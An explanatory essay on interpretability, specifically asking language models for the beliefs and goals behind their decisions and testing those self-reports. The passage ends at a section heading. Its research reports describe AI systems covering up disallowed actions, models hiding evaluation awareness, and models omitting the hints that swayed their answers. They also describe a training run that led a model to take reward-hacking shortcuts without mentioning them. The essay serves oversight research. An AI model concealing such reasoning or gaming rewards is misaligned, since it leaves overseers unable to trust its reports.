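# Asking neural networks for the beliefs and goals behind their decisions, and checking the answers

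## What does it mean to ask a network for its beliefs and goals?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a score for every fragment that could come next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. Companies now connect such models to other software, so the next piece of text may be a command that deletes a file or sends a message. People explain each other's actions by naming a belief and a desire. For example, she took the umbrella because she thought it would rain and she wanted to stay dry. Some researchers look for explanations of the same form for networks, a search that the philosopher David Chalmers calls propositional interpretability in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The target model is the network whose beliefs and goals are being studied, and a report is a statement in words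 of one of those beliefs or goals, no matter who or what produces it.

People want networks to report their beliefs and goals partly for practical reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) describes the work of a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

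### Tokens, layers, activations and weights

Before a language model can process a passage, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the network then keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer is one stage of the calculation, and a large model stacks many of them. Each layer takes the current list, works something out from it (and from the lists belonging to earlier tokens), and adds the result back:

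stream after the layer = stream before the layer + what the layer computed

At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. The layers that follow add whatever the network computes about the passage. By the last layer, the list holds enough information for a prediction, and multiplying it by one fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

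An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Chalmers puts its length at over 10,000 numbers for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but Anthropic has not published the exact figure. The weights are a different set of numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training sets them, and they then stay the same across conversations, while the activations change with every token.

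Anyone who has a network's weights can run it and record every activation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The hard part is turning ten thousand of these numbers into a sentence such as "the model took this file to be a backup".

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Beliefs and goals are what philosophers call propositional attitudes, which are attitudes to a proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers distinguishes these attitudes from propositions and concepts. *War* is a concept, *a war has begun* is a proposition, and believing that a war has begun, or aiming to bring one about, is an attitude to that proposition.

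Safety work needs to identify both the propositions a network represents and its attitudes toward them. If an investigator finds only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a network, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction never to do so. Knowing the full proposition resolves that ambiguity, but doesn't show whether the network believes the proposition or has it as a goal. A system that believes an earthquake or a war has occurred may be about to warn people, while a system that has the same event as its goal is dangerous. Chalmers makes the same point about lending. A model may correctly represent that banks often deny loans to members of some group, which is different from having those denials as a goal.

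Belief and desire are the standard pair of attitudes, and both come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today gives it a one in four chance. Utility is the rough counterpart for desire, though it has no natural zero or unit. Chalmers also lists intention and supposition. Supposition is especially important for language models because they are often used for fiction, role-play and hypothetical questions. A network partway through a thriller may well represent that there is a bomb in the building, and an investigator who records this as a belief has identified the right proposition but mistaken a supposition for a belief.

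Many people object to describing networks in terms of beliefs and goals because they think belief requires a mind, which a network lacks. Chalmers avoids this objection by using the terms more loosely. For example, it can be useful to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, even if it has no mind. He calls states of this broader kind generalized propositional attitudes, and expects that researchers will have to refine these concepts as they go, since "belief" and "desire" are vague even when applied to people. Below, "belief" and "goal" have this broader sense. A state must still meet some conditions to count as a belief, and there is a separate literature on what those conditions are.

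Chalmers surveyed the available tools in early 2025 and found that the most open-ended ones identified concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but had no general way of combining them into propositions. The tools that did identify propositions mostly handled one at a time, chosen in advance, and covered only belief-like states. None of the tools had an established way to identify goals, the attitude that the safety argument depends on.

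### Active and standing attitudes

A person who is fast asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, in the sense that a question would bring the belief out. Judging that France has won more medals than Australia is different because it happens at a particular moment. Philosophers call the first kind of state dispositional and the second occurrent; "standing" and "active" will do here. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights encode standing attitudes and the activations encode active ones. Whatever enables a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" is always present in its weights, but an activation carries the fact only when the tower comes up.

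This limits what anyone can learn from activations. A tool that reads them during a conversation about tax returns can find what the network is representing about tax returns. But if training has left the model with a standing goal that becomes active only when, say, it has access to a company's servers, the activations from the tax conversation may show no sign of that goal. The investigator has to find an input that makes the goal active, and so has to suspect something before looking.

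### The thought log

Chalmers turns all this into a concrete challenge, which he calls thought logging. The task is to build a second system that takes in the facts about a network's computation, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and writes out the network's propositional attitudes as they come and go. His toy example is a chess program. In slightly different words, its log would read:

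- Goal: to win the game.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): queen to f8 wins.
- Goal: to play queen to f8.
- Action: queen to f8.

The four lines explain the move the way we would explain a human player's. They also show what to check if the move was bad, since the program may have misjudged the position or may have been trying to do something other than win.

A complete log of a system's attitudes is impossible, because anything that believes *p* arguably also has a standing belief in *p or q*, for every *q*. Chalmers suggests ways to shorten the log: include only active attitudes, include the most significant ones by some measure, or let someone query the system for attitudes that meet a criterion. Each option requires whoever builds or uses the log to make a choice, and a poor choice can leave out the entry that mattered. A list of beliefs and goals alone also doesn't show which of them led the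 system to act. Chalmers would like the log to show which earlier attitudes led to which later ones ("reason logging") and which internal mechanisms produced them ("mechanism logging").

He expected the work to take decades, but part of it was done sixteen months after his draft. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that turns single activations into paragraphs of English. These paragraphs do not yet match the chess log, because they are free prose and nothing in the training sorts their contents into beliefs, goals and suppositions.

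### Solving for Karl

David Lewis posed the problem behind the thought log in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined an investigator who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, down to the charge on each particle, but nothing about what Karl believes, wants or means by his words. The investigator has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from the physical facts. The answer would be a list of entries, each stating that Karl believes or desires, to some degree and at some time, the proposition that a given sentence expresses. Chalmers points out that this is already a format for a thought log.

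Lewis thought that ordinary common sense about people supplies the constraints, and he wrote down six. His Rationalization Principle requires that the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of decision theory: of all the things Karl could have done, the one he did should have the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s, a),

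where *a* is an action, the sum runs over the possible situations *s*, P is Karl's credence and U is how much he wants that outcome.

The formula also shows why behaviour alone rarely reveals an agent's beliefs and goals. Suppose a software agent deletes a file. On one account, it has a credence of 0.9 that the file is clutter, values a tidy disk at 1, and values losing a useful file at −5. Deleting the file then scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, against 0 for leaving it alone. On another account, the agent is covering up something it was forbidden to do. It has a credence of 0.9 that the file records the act, values removing that record at 1, and is otherwise indifferent to the file. Deleting the file then scores 0.9, so deletion is rational on both accounts.

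Lewis also used the Principle of Charity to narrow the possible interpretations. Under this principle, we should interpret Karl as believing and desiring roughly what we would in his place, allowing for his different evidence and training. This is a sensible way to start interpreting a network's beliefs too, but it is risky for goals, because investigators are often trying to find out whether the network's goals resemble ours.

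The Manifestation Principle, which bears most directly on asking, is that Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy. The principle is a reason to ask a model what it believes, and the exception is the main reason to doubt its answer. Lewis suspected that there was a matching principle for desires but did not see how to state it. The other three principles (Truthfulness, Generativity and Triangle) deal mainly with the meanings of Karl's sentences.

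Lewis was responding to Donald Davidson, who had named radical interpretation and allowed his interpreter much less information. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson holds that the evidence must be available to someone who does not understand the speaker's language and cannot include detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs and intentions. The interpreter must therefore work out what the words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time. As Chalmers reads them, Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, while Lewis's can use all the physical facts, including what goes on inside the head. For AI, Chalmers adds a computational version, which starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

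Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones. He imagined an all-knowing investigator to dramatize that question, and insisted that the investigator's task was not a real-life one. Researchers studying a neural network are nearly in that investigator's position, since almost all the computational facts are recorded, but they still lack an agreed theory for getting from those facts to beliefs and goals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out an argument, which goes back to W. V. Quine, that no assignment of meanings and beliefs is uniquely correct. If that holds for networks, no amount of data will settle some disputes over what a model believed.

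### Where reports come from

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought. Chalmers acknowledges the appeal of treating this text as a ready-made thought log, since it is already in English and in whole propositions. But he notes that it can misstate why the model gave its answer, is likely to leave out attitudes that mattered, and has no special status for a system that does not use written steps to reason. The gap between what models write and how they reach their answers may be widening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

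*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a small example of how a model's output and internal state can differ without deception. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and it wrote out the count. They then used a tool that lists the words an activation disposes the model to say later. The list included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. But "halfway" is only a concept, and the researchers themselves supplied the proposition that the model was keeping track of its progress.

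An investigator can ask the target model in ordinary text what it took to be true or what it was aiming at. The answer, called a self-report, is easy to get. It may also reflect the model's actual internal states, since Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists an October 2025 paper with evidence that language models can introspect on those states.

The other source is a reader, a second model that takes the target model's activations as input and describes them in words. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a reader to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, called unverbalized evaluation awareness.

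Causal intervention is the rival approach, and it doesn't require a description from either model. The researcher changes the activations, by copying some in from another run or by adding a chosen direction to them, and measures how the output changes. For the agent that deleted the file, the researcher could suppress whatever in the activations seems to mark the file as incriminating, then run the agent again to see whether it still deletes the file.

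## What earns a belief or goal a place in the report?

A report on the agent that deleted a file could describe a mere pattern in the activations as a belief, or include a real belief that had nothing to do with the deletion. We need a general test for beliefs and goals to rule out the first error, and a test specific to the decision to rule out the second.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

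Smoke carries information about fire, because anyone who sees smoke becomes less unsure whether something is burning. The usual measure of this is mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise in learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have missed a payment. Finding out whether a given applicant has done so is worth one bit. If some pattern in a network's activations settles the matter every time, no surprise remains and the mutual information is one bit. If the pattern has nothing to do with missed payments, it is zero.

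Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three criteria for saying that a network represents something. One is that the network's activations carry information about it. Researchers can test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to answer one fixed question. If the probe also does well on inputs it was not trained on, the activations carry the information.

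But correlations are easy to find. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes that a rock conveys information just as a thermometer does, though only the thermometer seems to have the function of representing temperature. So Harding also requires that the network use the information to do its task. To test this, a researcher edits an activation so that it carries less information about the property, leaves it otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode it, so the researcher has to check the removal with every plausible probe. Leaving the rest unchanged is also difficult, because the same activation carries information about many other things, which a clumsy edit will damage.

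Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, is stricter about what counts as use. For Yetman, a state represents a feature only if it helps cause behaviour that concerns that feature, and only if that behaviour holds up when conditions change a little. Someone who mops up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is using the map, but not as a representation of the city. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody who navigates with it does anything about ink as a result.

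Harding's remaining criterion is that the state could, at least in principle, misrepresent. She imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classes "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation only makes sense if an activation can misrepresent a word. Information in the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense can't be wrong, because, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, nothing carries the information that *p* unless *p* is true.

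The standard of correctness therefore has to come from elsewhere, and *Use and usability* (2026) traces it to an assumption about what the system is for, or about the format in which the rest of the system can use the information. For example, a brain area that responds to both faces and face-like objects misrepresents a face-like object as a face only if we assume that faces are what matters to the animal. Otherwise, we could just as well say that the area correctly represents "face or something like one".

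Yetman would drop the misrepresentation criterion. A map that gets only Toronto's highways right will serve a driver who stays on them, while a perfect map will reliably mislead someone who holds it upside down. So a map's accuracy doesn't by itself explain whether its user succeeds or fails. That is a fair point about representation in general, but a weak reason to drop the criterion for beliefs. An investigator often wants to know whether a bad decision came from a false belief, and a state that couldn't be false wouldn't help answer that.

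The three criteria are so easy to meet that the metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat meets them all. The strip bends as the room warms, so its shape carries information about the temperature. It also works the switch, so the heating depends on its shape. And a candle underneath will bend the strip into its 75-degree shape in a 60-degree room, which keeps the heating off when it should be on. This result is consistent with Chalmers's view, which includes thermostats among the things that have generalized attitudes, but representing a temperature is still far from believing something in the way a person does.

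### Standards for belief in language models

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to produce its text. They set four standards for such a tag: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A tag can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

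Accuracy means that the tags should mostly be right about things the model ought to know. This is a testable form of the Principle of Charity. Accuracy alone is not enough, because on any set of well-settled facts many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" in earlier work, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences, so the probes had picked up something other than truth.

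Coherence means that the tags fit together. A model that gives *p* a high credence should give *not-p* a low one, rewording a sentence shouldn't change the answer, and the method should still work on sentences joined by "and" or "or". This standard is attractive because nobody has to know the facts to apply it. No one can say whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence is also too weak alone, since tags that tracked "most Westerners believe this" would be roughly coherent too.

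Uniformity requires a model to represent truth the same way across subjects, so that a method developed on sentences about cities also works on sentences about plants. There is some evidence that models don't always do this. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity mostly benefits the interpreter, and that a model could track truth differently in each subject and still have beliefs in some sense. If a model fails this standard, it is safer to conclude that a probe can't be trusted on new topics than that the model has no beliefs.

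Use is close to Harding's criterion of the same name, but it is harder to check for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers edit the activation for "people" from plural to singular, they know in advance that the model should switch from "are" to "is". But what a model should do with a true belief depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one will both do better with true beliefs, but they will write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose testing simple cases. For example, a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using the belief.

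They consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant, because anything that can tag a sentence as true can also tag a false one as true. The thermostat does badly by these standards. Its strip is accurate and the heating depends on it, but the thermostat has no state for "60 degrees and raining" and covers only one subject.

### The network that plays Othello

The best-studied test case is a small network that plays Othello, a board game on an 8-by-8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, and the network never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time,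 compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to work out from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This showed that the activations carried the information. To test whether the network used it, they paused the network partway through its calculation, adjusted its activations until the probe's answer for one square changed, and let the calculation finish. The network's moves now fitted the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, it made an average of 0.12 errors in listing the legal moves, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had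 no effect. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. An edited network represents the actual game incorrectly and chooses moves based on that error, so it also meets the misrepresentation criterion.

The follow-up shows why a report needs careful wording. Li and colleagues had needed fairly complex probes because linear ones never got below 20% error. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used probes to test whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes were then up to 99.6% accurate, and adding a vector to the activations changed the network's moves as well as the older, more elaborate edit had. "The disc on e4 is mine" is therefore a better translation of what the network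 represented than "The disc on e4 is black", which was slightly wrong.

By the standards above, the Othello network looks less like a believer than like a set of sixty-four well-connected detectors, one for each square. The probes use separate directions for every square, and nobody has found a general tag for "true" that covers them all. The result is at least not a fluke of one network, because Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and found that all of them learned the board layout. But *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how Othello models extrapolate from a small amount of new information, and found that they lean towards the set of legal next moves, which is less detailed than the board.

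Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the whole board. Editing its internal board still changed its moves in these late positions, so the network was still using the board. But a full and accurate description of the board, read from a late layer, may include squares that the network computed only after it had computed the legal moves.

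### Why goals are harder

All of these tests concern states that are supposed to fit the world. With a goal, the system instead acts to make the world fit the state. Yetman explicitly leaves such states out. Chalmers offers a rough principle for them, which is that a system desires *p* if it acts in ways that would bring *p* about if its beliefs were true. The thermostat with a candle under it satisfies this, because keeping the heating off would be a sensible way to get the room to 70 degrees if the room were really at 75. But the same behaviour also fits the goal of returning the *strip* to its 70-degree shape, whatever the room is like. No observation will distinguish the two goals, because the thermostat responds only to the strip.

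The practical obstacle to probing for goals is the lack of labels. To train a probe for the disc on e4, Li and colleagues could work out the true board from the list of moves, and a researcher can check "Paris is the capital of France" in an atlas. To label a goal, a researcher might use the instruction in the prompt, the objective the developers trained for, or the goal the model reports. But investigators are looking for cases in which the model's goal differs from these, and a probe trained on instructions will most likely detect instructions. Chalmers says only that it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals without independent information about them. Researchers seldom have that information unless they trained the goal into the model on purpose. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard, that most of a system's beliefs should be true, also has no counterpart for goals, because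 goals aren't true or false.

Othello gives a glimpse of what can be done instead. Li and colleagues took a single move and asked, for each square, how much the probability of that move would drop if they edited the network's representation of the square:

S(square) = probability of the move before the edit − probability after it

In the network trained on random legal games, the squares with high scores were almost always only those that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as they would to a player trying to win. The researchers suggest that an experienced player could guess the first network's goal from these maps alone. That may be true, but the researchers already knew what each network had been trained on. The maps also don't distinguish the goal of playing legally from the goal of predicting the next move in a transcript,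 because both goals favor the same moves in the random games.

### Which attitudes explain a refused loan?

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses an imaginary credit-scoring system called SmartCredit, whose output people read as "Lucie is high risk". Suppose a lender uses a language model for this job and it turns Lucie down. The model represents many things as it does so, and a report listing them all would be useless even if every entry were correct. It would also be endless, because it would have to include every "*p* or *q*", such as "she missed a payment or the moon is made of cheese".

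Chalmers's three ways to shorten the list have different effects. Keeping only active attitudes removes the cheese, along with everything else the model could infer but hasn't. It still leaves in many trivial active attitudes, such as the belief that the form is in English. It may also omit what mattered most, because a standing tendency to mark down applicants from one district could raise Lucie's risk score without the model ever actively judging that people from her district don't repay.

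Ranking attitudes by significance needs a scale, which Chalmers doesn't supply. Hornischer and Leitgeb, in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, have a candidate. They run a network on a sample of situations and treat each neuron's activations as evidence for or against the situations in which they occur. The strength with which a neuron favours a proposition is then

strength = ½ · log(odds of the proposition after the evidence ÷ odds before)

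In one of their examples, a neuron favours "this image shows a 3" with strength 2.36, which means it multiplies the odds by about 112. There is some causal evidence for the scores. In a network that reads handwritten digits, changing twenty neurons in one layer, chosen by their scores, always stopped the network from choosing the right digit, for nine of the ten digits. Pushing it towards a specific wrong digit worked about 60% of the time for most digits. A scale like this could show that Lucie's missed payment weighed more than her postcode, but not where to end the list of reasons. It also covers only reasons for believing something, not reasons for doing something.

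The remaining option is to query the system for attitudes that meet some criterion. Only this option starts from what the investigator wants to know, but the investigator still has to choose the criterion. The obvious one is that the decision would have been different without the attitude. If an investigator removes the model's belief that Lucie missed a payment, runs the model again, and it now approves the loan, the belief goes in the report. The Othello scores are a graded version of this test for a single move.

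Taken literally, this criterion again admits the belief "she missed a payment or the moon is made of cheese". A coherent system can't give up that belief without also giving up "she missed a payment", so its decision would have been different without the disjunction too. Yetman's condition on causal role solves the problem because it requires the test to remove an actual state of the network, and the disjunction need not correspond to anything in the activations.

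Overdetermination is a more serious problem. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has missed a payment, and also anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and both are true of Lucie. If we remove either belief, the model still refuses her, so neither belief passes the test and the report is empty, even though the decision is easy to understand. The natural fix is to remove beliefs in groups and report the smallest groups whose removal changes the outcome, but with twenty candidate beliefs there are 190 pairs to try, and 1,048,575 groups in all. Another fix is to count a belief if it *would* have made a difference in some other circumstances. The report would then include both beliefs about Lucie, but almost any belief makes a difference in some circumstances, so someone has to decide which circumstances are close enough to the actual ones to count.

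This matters most when one of the reasons is illegitimate. Herrmann and Levinstein worry about a model that interviews job candidates, uses race or gender in its recommendations, and gives other reasons for them. Suppose Lucie's district, which is a good guide to ethnicity, would have led the model to reject her application even with a clean record. Because she also missed a payment, removing the belief about her district doesn't change the decision. A test that removes one belief at a time will therefore not detect the discrimination, and the report will lack the entry a regulator would most want. A belief whose removal changes the decision belongs in the report, but a belief that fails this test shouldn't be left out until someone has tried the same model on applicants with no missed payments.

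Trivial background beliefs cause the opposite problem, because they pass the test. If the model hadn't believed that the application was for a loan, or that missed payments are a bad sign, it wouldn't have refused. People ordinarily deal with this by explaining a contrast, such as why Lucie was refused when her neighbour got a loan last week. Beliefs that the model held in both cases then drop out of the explanation. But so does "people from this district don't repay", if Lucie and the neighbour both live there. To detect a belief like that, an investigator has to compare Lucie with an applicant who differs from her in the suspected respect, here the district, which again requires suspecting something first.

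Even then, the test may not distinguish a goal from a belief. Suppose two models refuse Lucie a loan because of the group she belongs to. One aims to keep members of that group from borrowing. The other copies past lending decisions and believes, correctly, that lenders usually turned such people down. Removing the belief that Lucie belongs to the group would reverse both models' decisions. To tell the models apart, an investigator has to change a different belief, for instance by making each believe that a refusal will send Lucie to a rival lender who will accept her. This would give the first model a reason to try something else to stop her from borrowing, but would give the second no reason to act differently.

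### Objections to ascribing attitudes at all

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' objection that a language model has no beliefs or goals to report because it only predicts the next word. They argue that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and people track the truth about many things because doing so helps. There is also evidence against the objection that models only retrieve memorized patterns. The Othello network played legally in positions from an opening it had never seen, and Yetman cites a similar result for colours. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They also shifted all the pairings together, which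 kept the relations between colours the same but made every pairing new, so a model relying on memorized pairs would have failed. The model scored 36% on this version and 13% when the pairings were randomly scrambled.

These results show that some networks use representations, but not that any given model believes any given thing. Models also contradict themselves when the wording of a question changes. Chalmers suggests treating such cases as we treat people who half-believe something. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a false belief, but if its answer changes with the prompt, it has at most a belief relative to a context, which a report should state.

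Another objection is that belief and desire are the wrong vocabulary. Chalmers grants that an account of the algorithm may often predict a system's behaviour better than an account of its beliefs and desires. But he argues that an account of the algorithm may be too complicated for people to follow, won't give the system's reasons, and can miss what different cases have in common. Yetman borrows an example of the last problem from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. When a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by many routes, we can explain them all simply by where it represents the feeder to be and what it is after, whereas the physical explanation is different for every route.

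Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object more to the method than to the words. They argue that matching internal features to everyday psychological categories is too fragile to deliver what people need from it. The probes that failed on negated sentences illustrate this fragility. But behaviour is ambiguous too, as the deleted file showed. The criterion of use already ties every internal finding to behaviour, so the sensible response to fragile probes is to insist on that criterion.

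The last objection is that what a state means depends partly on things outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes is a chemical other than H₂O. A person there could be just like one of us in every internal respect relevant to thinking about the liquid, and still not have beliefs about water. Chalmers suggests that interpreters use facts about the environment when they have them, and otherwise use descriptions that don't depend on those facts, such as "the clear liquid around here".

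The difference has practical consequences for Lucie. Two lenders could train their models on different kinds of records, one on who failed to repay and the other on whom its loan officers turned down. If the records happened to match, the models could end up with identical weights. "High risk" would then arguably mean *unlikely to repay* in one model and *unlikely to be approved by our staff* in the other, and no one could tell which from the activations. *Making AI Intelligible* adds that the model may be tracking some cluster of properties for which we have no word. A careful report would state that the model classified Lucie as similar to the applicants marked as bad in its training records, and readers would then have to find out what those marks recorded.

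## How far can the model's own account be trusted?

The easiest way to find out why an agent deleted a file is to ask it, or to read its chain of thought if it wrote one. To measure how often these accounts are wrong or incomplete, researchers need decisions for which they already know at least one real reason.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test a model's account of a decision by planting a reason for it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model answers A without the hint and B with it, the hint changed its answer, and an accurate explanation should mention it.

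Miles Turpin and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged the labels in the worked examples to follow a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning left out the cause. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are not signs of honesty. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

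Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted this share better than its size did. The percentages also depend heavily on how the answers are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The choice of hint may matter even more. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so the results may overstate how often models acknowledge hints in general.

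Reasoning models produce two texts, the "thinking" and the answer that the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen a wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both texts for words that would reveal the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
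| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case. Its thinking contained the keywords 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. It is therefore worth reading the thinking, when it is available, before relying on the answer. But the figures for thinking are probably too high. Keywords such as "pattern" and "source" can easily turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning, and a model can mention the professor while denying that the professor's opinion matters. Some of the models would also have picked the same wrong answer without a hint.

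Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) also affected the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair guide to how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept writing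 about its shortcuts about as often as before. The first run was small and did not contribute to any released model, but Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

When a model's account omits something, the model may have had the information and left it out, or it may never have had it in a form it could report. The first explanation seems more likely for the 55.4% of cases where only the thinking mentions the hint. Either could explain the 11.8% with no mention anywhere. Honesty training might help when the model leaves out information it has, but it can't make a model report information it doesn't have.

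### What self-knowledge requires

A model can describe itself correctly without knowing anything about its own state. For example, it may call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because that description appeared in its training data. Belinda Li defines introspection more strictly in the essay *Introspective Interpretability* (dated February 2024, though it discusses work from late 2025). By this definition, a model is introspective if its explanations of itself show self-consistency, causality and privileged access.

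Self-consistency means that the explanations match how the model behaves or what happens inside it. Suppose a medical model tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user suggests, even against the clinical evidence. If it is self-consistent, its explanations will mention that the user's suggestion influenced the diagnosis. Causality means that changing the explanations also changes the behavior or internal processes they describe, and vice versa. If developers train the model to stop deferring to users, its explanations should change too. If they train it only to say that it ignores users' suggestions, it should start to ignore them. Li admits that it may be impossible to enforce causality for every kind of change.

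A model, M1, has privileged access to itself if its explanations of itself are better, judged by consistency and causality, than those of a different model, M2, that has the same resources for training and answering and can see everything M1 reads and writes. Without this comparison, M1 could pass by running through what it would do in various cases and describing the results, which M2 could do equally well by running M1. If M2 can explain the decision just as well, an investigator may as well use M2, since it would not be hiding its own misconduct.

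A test of self-knowledge about beliefs shows how easily this condition can fail. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted a fact they knew, such as one presenting Rome as the capital of France. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the strengths into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from 30 labelled examples. For the answer the model knew to be right, Llama 3-70B predicted the correct level 46% of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48%. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, then trained probes only on the fixed lists of numbers that represent names like "France" and "Rome" before any layer has run. The probes scored 50% and 57%. They learned from many more than 30 examples, so this was not the equal comparison that Li's definition requires. But it shows that a model could do this well from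 the names alone, perhaps because some places appear in text more often than others.

### Planting a thought

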